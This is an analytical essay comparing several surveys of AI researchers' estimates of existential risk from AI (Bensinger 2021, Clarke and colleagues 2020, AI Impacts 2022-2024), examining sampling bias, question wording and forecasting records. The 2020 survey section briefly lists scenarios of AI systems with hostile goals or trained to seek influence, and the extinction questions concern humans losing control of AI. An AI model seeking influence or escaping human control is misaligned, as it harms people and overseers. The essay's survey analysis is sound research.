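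The same difficulty arises outside this survey. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that the meaning of "existential catastrophe" is still not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Philosophers who study the subject have not settled on a definition, so the survey's 44 respondents are unlikely to have all used the same one.

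### The failed prediction

To test his 2017 prediction, Bensinger looked at the 19 respondents who named one of the five organisations (MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind) and did technical or strategy research. Of these, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% to Q1, which he considered reasonably close to the original claim. That share was well short of the 80% he had predicted. Among the technical researchers alone, it was 10 of 15 (67%).

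The result depends heavily on whether answers of exactly 10% count. People tend to choose round numbers, and five of the 19 gave that answer, which was also the most common answer to Q1 in the whole survey. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met the condition, and he would have been right.

Still, his prediction as written was wrong, and other ways of counting don't make it correct. Including the safety and strategy researchers who gave no affiliation brings the share to 21 of 34, or 62%. Without the five people from MIRI, only 6 of the remaining 14 gave answers above 10%, which fits what Carlsmith had said about researchers elsewhere. If worried people were also more likely to reply, the true share was even lower.

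Bensinger attributed part of the difference to changes in the field since 2017, but accepted that the result also cast doubt on his original claim. He thought he should have hedged more when he repeated it. Shah had suspected, though with less confidence, that the claim was false even in 2017, but the survey can't show whether he was right.

Some readers, by contrast, guessed too low. Shortly before releasing the results, Bensinger described the survey in a post and invited people to guess the answers. One reader, whose own answer to Q1 was about 4%, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The actual mean was 30% and the median was 20%. The reader also overestimated how many respondents would come from MIRI, which should have made the guess too high.

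The survey is less informative about Carlsmith's 5% because his estimate covered only the years to 2070 and only one kind of disaster, while Q1 and Q2 have no time limit. He had also told Bensinger that he was unsure of the figure, giving a low estimate of 0.1% and a high one of 40%.

### The surveyor's influence

Many recipients would have known that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. He listed three ways this might have affected the results. People who had followed his exchange with Carlsmith might have anchored on the numbers they saw there. Some might have wanted to give an answer he would approve of. His colleagues might have been more eager than others to reply.

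He could check only the last of these. MIRI staff made up 17 of the roughly 117 recipients, or 15%, and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, or 19%. This is reassuring, since one fewer reply from MIRI would have made the shares almost equal. But the 17 people who named no employer, whose answers were high on average, could include more MIRI staff. The check also can't show whether the more worried people within each organisation were the ones who replied.

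Shah (2021) discussed the survey two weeks after the results appeared, in *How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his alignment research newsletter. He called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and full of selection biases, and told readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

Bensinger's later use of the survey in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) is open to this objection. He wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given a double-digit probability to Q2. Of the 43 respondents who named a single number, 39 gave 10% or more, so the percentage is correct for them, but most of the people invited did not reply. The list also included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and left out FHI, which more respondents had named than any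 other organisation.

A commenter compared citing the survey to claiming that most philosophers believe in God on the evidence that most specialists in the philosophy of religion do. The comparison is fair if someone uses the survey to show what AI researchers in general believe, or how large the risk is. But even if everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, the survey still supports the narrower conclusion that at least a third of those invited saw at least a 10% chance that misaligned AI will drastically reduce the value of humanity's future.

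## Why a 2020 survey of the same field gave lower numbers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed much the same field with a similar question nine months before Bensinger did. Their respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% for misaligned AI alone.

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Some worked independently, but most belonged to one of about a dozen organisations. These included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, all of which Bensinger also surveyed. They also included AI Impacts, the Montreal machine learning institute Mila and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

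The 2020 survey's main aim was to learn which kinds of AI catastrophe specialists found most likely, since writers had proposed several new scenarios that few people had examined closely. The overall probability of a catastrophe was a side question. The published report leaves out the answers to that question, but one of the three researchers gave them in a comment under Bensinger's results.

They used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes deliberate misuse, wars that would not have become catastrophes without AI, and futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall drastically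 short of what they could have achieved.

It even covers some disasters in which AI plays no part. A reader gave the example of a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, if anyone had built one by then. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

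| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 23% | 10% |
| The same, within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| The same, if effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists put no more money or work into AI safety and governance | 32% | 25% |

Individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). The 50-year question covers the period to 2070, as Carlsmith's estimate did, and its median answer was also 5%, the figure Bensinger had criticised as far too confident. Respondents to this survey, however, were counting war and misuse as well as misaligned AI. The last row suggests that they thought their own community's work made a large difference, though people who chose that work as a career are not neutral judges of it.

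The scenario questions took such a catastrophe as given and asked how likely each of these was to have caused it:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
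- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which ends in catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI in some other way.
- Something else happens.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual respondents spread their estimates much less evenly. 89% gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Most respondents (69%) said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

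The list of options may have influenced the averages. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people assigning probabilities to a set of events drift towards giving each event an equal share, so their answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. In the 2020 survey, three of the six options describe misaligned AI, so equal shares would give those three a total of 50%. The median respondent's total for them was exactly 50%. If the survey had offered misaligned AI as one option out of four, respondents might have given it a lower probability.

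### The size of the gap

| | August 2020 | May 2021 (Q2) |
|---|---|---|
| What the question covers | Misaligned AI, misuse, AI-related war and more | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Form of the answer | Choice from a list | Any number |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 30% |

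These results are the reverse of what we should expect. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a drastic loss from misaligned AI should give at least 30% when the question also includes misuse and war, as long as they have the same size of loss in mind.

The scenario answers make the difference harder to explain. If a typical respondent in 2020 gave 10% overall and attributed half of it to misaligned AI, that implies about 5% for roughly what Q2 covers. This estimate is rough because the product of two medians may not match any respondent's answer, the "other" scenarios may include some cases of misalignment, and the list of scenarios may have partly influenced the one-half figure, but it is still far below 30%.

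A few extreme answers can't account for the difference. The median in 2020 was 10%, so at least half of the respondents answered 10% or less. In 2021 the lower quartile for Q2 was 15%, so at most about a quarter of respondents gave an answer of 10% or less.

The 2021 survey may have been the unusual one. Bensinger's results ranked about fourth highest of 15 when a reader compared them with a database they kept of published estimates of existential risk from AI. The comparison is loose because many of the lower estimates covered only this century or only one kind of disaster. Bensinger thinks people hold back high estimates in public. That might explain why published estimates are low, but not why the two surveys differ, since both kept respondents' names private. One person who took the 2020 survey expected respected colleagues to say 10%, and recalled feeling odd about answering 65% but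 doing so anyway.

### Differences in who answered

MIRI staff gave much higher answers than anyone else in 2021, and they made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, up from 2% in 2020. In Bensinger's published data, removing the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer lowers the mean for Q2 from 40% to 28%, but lowers the median only from 30% to 26%. MIRI's larger share could explain a good part of the gap between the two surveys' means, but very little of the gap between their medians.

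The other organisations also differed. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 survey went to several groups he left out, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He thought the 2020 sample probably contained fewer AI researchers and more people mainly concerned with something other than AGI.

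Two parts of this explanation can be tested, and neither explains much of the gap. OpenAI's six respondents had a mean of about 21% on Q2, so including them lowered the 2021 figures. A larger share of governance researchers in 2020 would help explain that survey's lower numbers, but even the ten people in Bensinger's survey who did only governance or strategy work had a median of 16.5% on Q2, above the 2020 survey's 10%.

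Explaining the difference further would require the 2020 answers broken down by employer. FHI researchers took part in both surveys, so comparing their answers would show whether similar people gave different numbers. But the three researchers who ran the 2020 survey had promised that nobody else would see the raw data, a promise they later found limiting.

The 2020 respondent who had answered 65% suggested that the earlier survey had reached people with less expertise, who might defer to what they took to be the expert consensus. If they inferred that consensus from cautious public statements, their answers would be too low. The 2020 invitation was meant for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, which counts somewhat against this idea, though the respondents may not have done so.

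Both surveys were small, so could luck explain the gap? Two random samples from the same population will usually have slightly different means, and the standard error measures how large such a difference tends to be. For samples of n₁ and n₂ people with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

(The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.) The standard deviation of the 2020 answers is unpublished, but it can't exceed 42 points. With a mean of 23%, the widest possible spread would have 23% of people answering 100% and everyone else answering 0%. For Q2, the mean, the range and the mean absolute deviation together limit it to about 35 points. Assuming that all 75 people answered the 2020 question, the standard error is at most

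√(42²/75 + 35²/43) ≈ 7 points.

The actual gap between the means is 17 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than two standard errors less than 5% of the time, and the true standard error is probably smaller than this upper limit. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may have widened it.

That calculation treats the respondents as random samples, which they were not. About 74 of the people Bensinger invited gave no usable number. The mean for everyone he invited would be 23% only if those 74 averaged about 13%, a third of the mean among people who answered. That would require worried people to have been much more willing to reply. No published figure rules this out, but the 2020 survey had 60 non-respondents of its own. If worried people were more willing to answer that survey too, its 23% is also too high.

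### Differences in how the question was put

The 2020 respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities, ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two (95% and 100%) were above 90%. Bensinger, whose own survey asked for a number, argued that so many fine distinctions at the low end would suggest to respondents that low answers were normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to see one as high as 65%, although he doubted that the order mattered much.

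The researchers used a list because a survey specialist had advised them that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. But a list that makes it easier to express a 0.01% risk may also make such a risk seem more reasonable.

Psychologists have found effects of this kind in answers to questions about everyday habits. People who are unsure how often they do something take the range of options as a hint about what is usual. *Asking difficult questions* reports an experiment with 133 people, in which respondents gave higher estimates when the scale offered high values than when it offered low ones. The effect was greater for more difficult tasks. Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe is very difficult, and the 2020 respondents rated their confidence in their answers low, with a median of 2 on the scale from 0 to 6.

 

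These findings don't apply directly to the 2020 survey, however, because the habit experiments compared scales that covered different ranges, whereas the 2020 list went up to 100% and was only spaced unevenly. Someone convinced that the risk was 60% could still choose 60%. The list probably lowered the answers of people who had no firm number in mind, but we can't tell by how much from either survey, because each used a single format for everyone. A future survey could measure the effect by giving half its respondents the list and the other half an empty box.

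The wording may have had a similar effect. One of the 2020 researchers thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases were meant to be roughly equivalent. Some people might also have read "existential catastrophe" as meaning only extinction, since respondents often skip definitions. But Bensinger's respondents could see his survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", and the 2020 definition also contained the word "drastic".

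Comments from 2021 confirm that some respondents' answers depended on how they interpreted the question. One person's answer to Q2 would have dropped from 50% to 15% under a narrower interpretation. But the comments don't show how the same people would have answered the 2020 question. The 2020 team tested their questionnaire on about ten people, who thought aloud while filling it in during a call. Even so, one team member later concluded that vague concepts had probably led respondents to interpret the questions differently without anyone noticing.

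Bensinger worried that his debate with Carlsmith had influenced respondents, but he didn't ask who had read it, so the data can't test this. The direction of any influence is also unclear, because the most prominent number in the debate was Carlsmith's 5%. A wish to agree with Bensinger would more clearly have raised the answers, but the data can't test that either.

The difference probably has several causes. MIRI's larger share raised the 2021 mean, and the answer list and the wording probably explain some of the difference between the medians, though how much is unknown. Self-selection could be as important as either.

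### Quoting the two surveys

Someone who wants a single number for what specialists believe could cite one survey for 10% or the other for 30%. That threefold difference is reason enough not to present either figure as the view of the field. A fair citation would give the number of respondents and what they were asked, and would mention the other survey. In each survey, though, at least half of the respondents put the risk they were asked about at 10% or more.

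*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* first reports the 2020 median correctly, as a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, but by the end of the post describes it as the probability that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The 2020 question also covered war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive, so the typical respondent's probability of extinction from unaligned AI was probably well below 10%.

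## The 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys of AI authors

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 37 times as many as the 2020 survey of specialists, so chance affects its results much less. But a large sample can still overrepresent people who are worried about AI, and even a representative sample of AI researchers may be bad at predicting the future.

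### Design of the three surveys

AI Impacts sent the 2022 survey to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because another survey was using the other half of the address list. Of those invited, 738 (17%) replied.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and invited everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses responded. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those in the two earlier surveys.

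Grace and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether payment would increase the response rate. They offered one in twenty authors $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and invited another one in twenty without a reward. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also sent at least four reminders. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

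Adding venues in 2023 seems to have had little effect on the comparison with 2022. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their answers were very similar to everyone else's. The two groups' predicted dates for HLMI differed by three months, and their dates for most individual tasks differed by less than half a year.

The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. In October 2025, Grace still described its results as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since announced them, calling the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had more respondents. The announcement does not include probabilities for good or bad outcomes.

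### The five-outcome question after 2016

The table compares median answers to the five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues break down the 2023 medians by where respondents worked. The 2019 column comes from a survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues summarise. The 524 participants in that survey had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conference.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 | 2023, academia | 2023, industry |
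|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The probability given to an extremely good outcome has fallen the most, from an overall median of 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three of these AI Impacts surveys.

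The median of 5% looks steadier than the opinions behind it because people like round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The middle respondent was therefore among the fifth who answered at least 5% but less than 10%. In 2022, 48% answered 10% or more. The median was still 5%, but it would have doubled if another three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%.

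The mean did change, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Part of the drop came from the smaller number of people who answered 10% or more, but these people's answers must also have become lower. Suppose that everyone below 10% gave an average of 2% in both years. The average among people who answered 10% or more must then have been about 27% in 2022 and 20% in 2023:

0.48 × 27 + 0.52 × 2 ≈ 14

0.38 × 20 + 0.62 × 2 ≈ 9

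If the high answers had still averaged 27% and only the number of people giving them had changed, the mean would have fallen to 11.5%. On these assumptions, the change in the number of high answers and the change in their average each account for about half of the drop. Neither change was large enough to move the median from 5%.

The 5-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the answers in both years had the widest spread that their means allow, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.6 points.

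Incomplete questionnaires might explain some of the drop in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the five-outcome question, whereas 2,704 of 2,778 did in 2023. If the people who gave up early in 2022 were less worried about AI than those who continued, that year's mean was too high. But even if all 179 of them had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean.

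Respondents in 2023 therefore probably saw slightly less danger, on average, than those in 2022. They weren't more hopeful, however, because the mean probability they gave to extremely good outcomes was also lower. Both changes shifted probability towards milder outcomes.

### Individual answers

To show how individuals answered, Grace and colleagues plotted a random 800 of the 2023 responses as thin vertical bars. Each bar has up to five bands, one for each outcome, and the height of a band is the probability that the person gave to that outcome. The bars are ordered from the most optimistic respondent to the most pessimistic, and the answers change gradually from extreme optimism on the left to extreme pessimism on the right.

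In the full sample, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome, such as human flourishing, and an extremely bad one, such as extinction. Many who gave a high probability to bad outcomes also gave a high probability to good ones.

Sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists is therefore misleading. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists (48%) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group, about a third of all respondents, could accurately be described either as expecting AI to turn out well or as seeing a serious risk of disaster. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

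The median hides this mixture, and so does the mean. Individual respondents were uncertain, and they also differed from one another.

The average forecasts for HLMI have a narrower margin of error in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of respondents, not to agreement among them. With 2,704 answers, the estimate of the average can be very precise even if hardly any respondents hold the average view.

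### Concerns and priorities

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, and 86% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed with 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, each drew that level of concern from 73%. The scenario closest to the usual worry about alignment, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, came seventh in Grace and colleagues' ranking by level of concern.

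Respondents may have called a scenario concerning because it would be terrible or because they expected it to happen, and the survey didn't separate the two reasons. The ranking therefore doesn't show that they thought a catastrophe unlikely. Someone could reasonably be more concerned about deepfakes, which already exist, than about a disaster they think has a 5% chance of happening.

The share of those asked who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. It then rose slightly to 70% in 2023, while the mean probability assigned to extremely bad outcomes fell.

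When asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower progress than at present, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. Only 5% chose "much slower". A majority of those asked (55%) believed that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns, so respondents could have been thinking of the public, the press or other researchers.

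### The 85% who didn't reply

Scientific American warned in the subheading of its article on the 2023 survey that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. The low response rate is an obvious possible source of such a bias.

A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey of this size, though the results could still be biased. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and lower rates for longer mailing lists, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

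Better evidence comes from how they recruited people. The invitations were vague about the topic, and the $50 gave people with no strong opinions a reason to take part. But the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series and named some of the researchers and their affiliations, including AI Impacts. Anyone who followed the links, or remembered the news coverage of the earlier results, could have guessed that the survey would ask about catastrophe.

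About 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The software didn't let people skip the five-outcome question. It is therefore unlikely that worried people answered the risk questions while others skipped them. That possibility is harder to rule out for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers. The two groups differed in several ways:

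- People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as authors in general.

The underrepresentation of industry researchers probably has little effect on the risk figures. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% among both academics and people in industry. Those in industry gave somewhat higher probabilities to good outcomes, so including the right number of them would make the overall results slightly more optimistic.

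Highly cited authors answered much like respondents as a whole. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years. If these longer-serving researchers were less likely to reply, the survey slightly overstates the field's concern.

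The comparison can't rule out a difference in opinion between people with similar careers. Of two professors at the same university with equally many citations, the one who worries about AI might reply and the other might not. Grace and colleagues answer this partly by noting that few respondents had a long-standing interest in the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. This makes it unlikely that committed activists dominate the sample, but the figures cover only the top answer. Grace and colleagues also report that 1,113 respondents (40%) had thought about the social impacts either "a lot" or "a great deal", and nobody knows the equivalent share among people who didn't reply.

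Since 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so. A comparison of job titles and citation counts could easily miss that nine-point gap. The headline figure of 5% is therefore not very secure, and the true median could well be 2% or 3%.

Serious concern is not confined to a handful of people in the field, even if no non-respondent shares it. About 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and more than 1,000 gave it at least 10%. If every non-respondent would have answered 0%, these groups would still make up 8% and 6% of all the authors with working addresses.

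Other surveys give some reassurance, but they have the same weakness. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The 327 participants were only 5% of the people the survey was meant to represent. The 2019 survey by Zhang and others had a response rate of 20%, higher than in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Worried people being more likely to reply would explain this pattern. But the 2016 survey had a response rate of 21% and a median of 5%, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

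AI Impacts could test for this bias more directly by comparing opinions instead of careers. Some members of the unpaid pilot group presumably replied before they were offered any money. If people interested in AI risk are more likely to respond, these volunteers should have given higher risk estimates than people in the paid group. The samples would be small, because each pilot group contained only about 1,000 authors.

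### The respondents' record as forecasters

Even a perfect sample of researchers might predict poorly. Respondents to the surveys predicted when AI would be able to do particular tasks, so many of their forecasts can be checked against events. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into an average curve for each task, as in 2016.

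The 2023 survey added a task that seemed especially remote, in which AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no further human help. (In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.) The average curve reached 50% probability around the middle of the century, close to the date for HLMI and about 20 years later than the date for writing a novel good enough to be a bestseller. The 2024 respondents were no more optimistic, with a median date of about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

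In September 2026, less than two years after the 2024 survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of success by 2054 usually allows some chance of success as early as 2026, so a single early success can surprise even a good forecaster. It is harder to explain hundreds of solved problems as bad luck. Respondents had apparently expected difficult mathematics to be among the last things AI would learn to do, but AI did it before having any large effect on employment.

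Other evidence suggests that AI researchers tend to expect technical progress too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that AI experts underpredicted progress by even more than professional forecasters did. Two of its examples are tasks from the AI Impacts list that experts had thought were years away: writing a good high-school history essay, and answering easily googled questions better than an expert.

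Todd ranks the groups differently. In the forecasts he reviewed for 2025 and 2026, superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. The two rankings cover different years and questions, so both could be right. In both, AI experts expected slower progress than occurred.

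The errors don't all go in the same direction, though. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 put 15 of the 18 tasks shared with the 2016 survey further into the future than respondents in 2016 did, which suggests that the 2016 group was too optimistic about many of them. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Researchers may underestimate how quickly AI gains abilities in the laboratory but predict fairly accurately how quickly it changes the rest of the world.

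Some respondents also had trouble with the form of the questions. In 2023, roughly 200 people, about 7% of respondents, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of a task being feasible within 10 years than within 20. These answers are inconsistent, since anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Grace and colleagues removed them.

They suggest that the average of many noisy forecasts can still be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel out, but it works badly when most people make the same mistake. On mathematics, researchers' average forecast was off by decades because most of them erred in the same direction.

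The same could be true of their risk estimates, but the forecasting record doesn't show in which direction. The five-outcome question sets no date for HLMI, so a person who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054 can move that date decades closer without contradicting their answer about the long-run outcome. People who underestimated AI's abilities may have underestimated the good it could do just as easily as the harm.

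Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 percentage points. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so people who learn that they underestimated its speed might be expected to raise their estimates of the danger. The two surveys had different samples, so the averages can't show how any individual's views changed. They are still a reason not to assume that researchers who were surprised by the results of 2026 would now give higher estimates of the risk.

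## How the wording of the risk question changes the answer

AI Impacts added questions about extinction to its survey in 2022. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control over AI gave it a higher probability, on average, than other respondents gave to extinction from AI of any kind, even though the second outcome includes the first.

### The three extinction questions

In the general version, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the loss-of-control version, the cause is instead "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, which AI Impacts introduced in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

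| Version | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 19 points |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 29 points |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
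| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

Grace and colleagues also report that in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the general version, 51% on the loss-of-control version and 41% on the 100-year version. They write "at least" in the abstract but "greater than 10%" in the text. "At least" must be right, because the median for loss of control was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%.

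### A narrower event with a higher probability

Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which also covers cases such as people using AI they fully control to design a deadly virus. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so only the groups' answers contradict each other. This matters because AI Impacts formed the groups at random. If every respondent would have answered both versions consistently, the general version should have produced a mean and a median at least as high as the loss-of-control version, apart from chance. A reversal too large for chance means that some people give a higher answer to the loss-of-control version than they would have given to the general one. It doesn't show how many people do this, because the 3.2-point gap between the 2023 means could come from everyone answering about three points higher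 or from one person in ten answering 32 points higher. It also doesn't show that anyone would defend both answers after seeing the questions side by side.

Chance is a poor explanation. The standard error of the difference between the 2023 means is

√(26²/661 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.2 points.

The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was in the same direction, but at 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, it would be unconvincing on its own.

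Rounding explains more, at least for the medians, because almost nobody answers 7%, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*. The share of people answering 10% or more rose only from 47% on the general version to 51% on the loss-of-control version. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it moved the median from 5% to 10%. Thezvi thinks the "real" median is about 8% and both published medians are misleading.

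But rounding can't explain the gap between the means. If four people in a hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points. Most of the gap must come from much higher answers. The interquartile ranges confirm this. For loss of control, the range was 29 points wide, and since nobody can answer below zero, its upper end was at least 29%. For the general version, the range was 19 points wide, and since its lower end can't have been above the median of 5%, its upper end was at most 24%. The widths were the same in 2022.

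One possible reason the narrower question drew higher answers is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the detail makes the event easier to imagine. This explanation was suggested by thezvi, who also wondered whether mentioning loss of control biases people or reminds them of a danger they had overlooked. If people needed the reminder, the answers to the general version are too low, but if the wording biased them, the answers to the loss-of-control version are too high.

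The question's grammar may also have raised some answers. Respondents can read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimate only the chance that it would cause extinction. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that humans lose control and a one-in-three chance that this leads to extinction. The correct answer is 10%, but someone who assumes the loss of control would answer 33%. A few such misreadings would mainly raise the high answers, as happened in both years. AI Impacts could check for this by asking for the two probabilities separately.

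### Changes of wording and changes of event

Two versions of the question may get different answers because they ask about different events, rather than because of framing. The version with a 100-year limit excludes any catastrophe after about 2123, so its answers should be lower, and they were. Its mean was 1.8 points below that of the general version, which could be chance. The share answering at least 10% was 41%, compared with 47% for the general version, and that difference probably isn't chance.

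The time limit made little difference, since the mean for the next 100 years was almost nine-tenths of the mean for all time. Respondents may have paid little attention to the limit, or they may have expected most of the danger to come this century, which would fit their average date of 2047 for HLMI better than their date of 2116 for full automation of labor.

In 2023, the five-outcome question drew lower answers than the general extinction question, with a mean of 9% instead of 16.2%, and 38% of respondents instead of 47% giving at least 10%. This difference is harder to explain, because the five-outcome question assumes HLMI and its worst category isn't limited to extinction, both of which should usually raise the answers.

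Could the extra risk come from AI that falls short of HLMI? Let p be the probability that HLMI will ever exist. A person's overall probability of extinction from AI is then roughly

p × (risk if HLMI exists) + (1 − p) × (risk if it never does).

The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with HLMI and the risk without it, so it always lies between the two. If the risk with HLMI is 9%, the overall risk can exceed 9% only if AI is more dangerous in futures without HLMI. With a 90% chance that HLMI arrives, an overall risk of 16.2% would require an 81% risk in the futures where it never does, which hardly anyone can believe.

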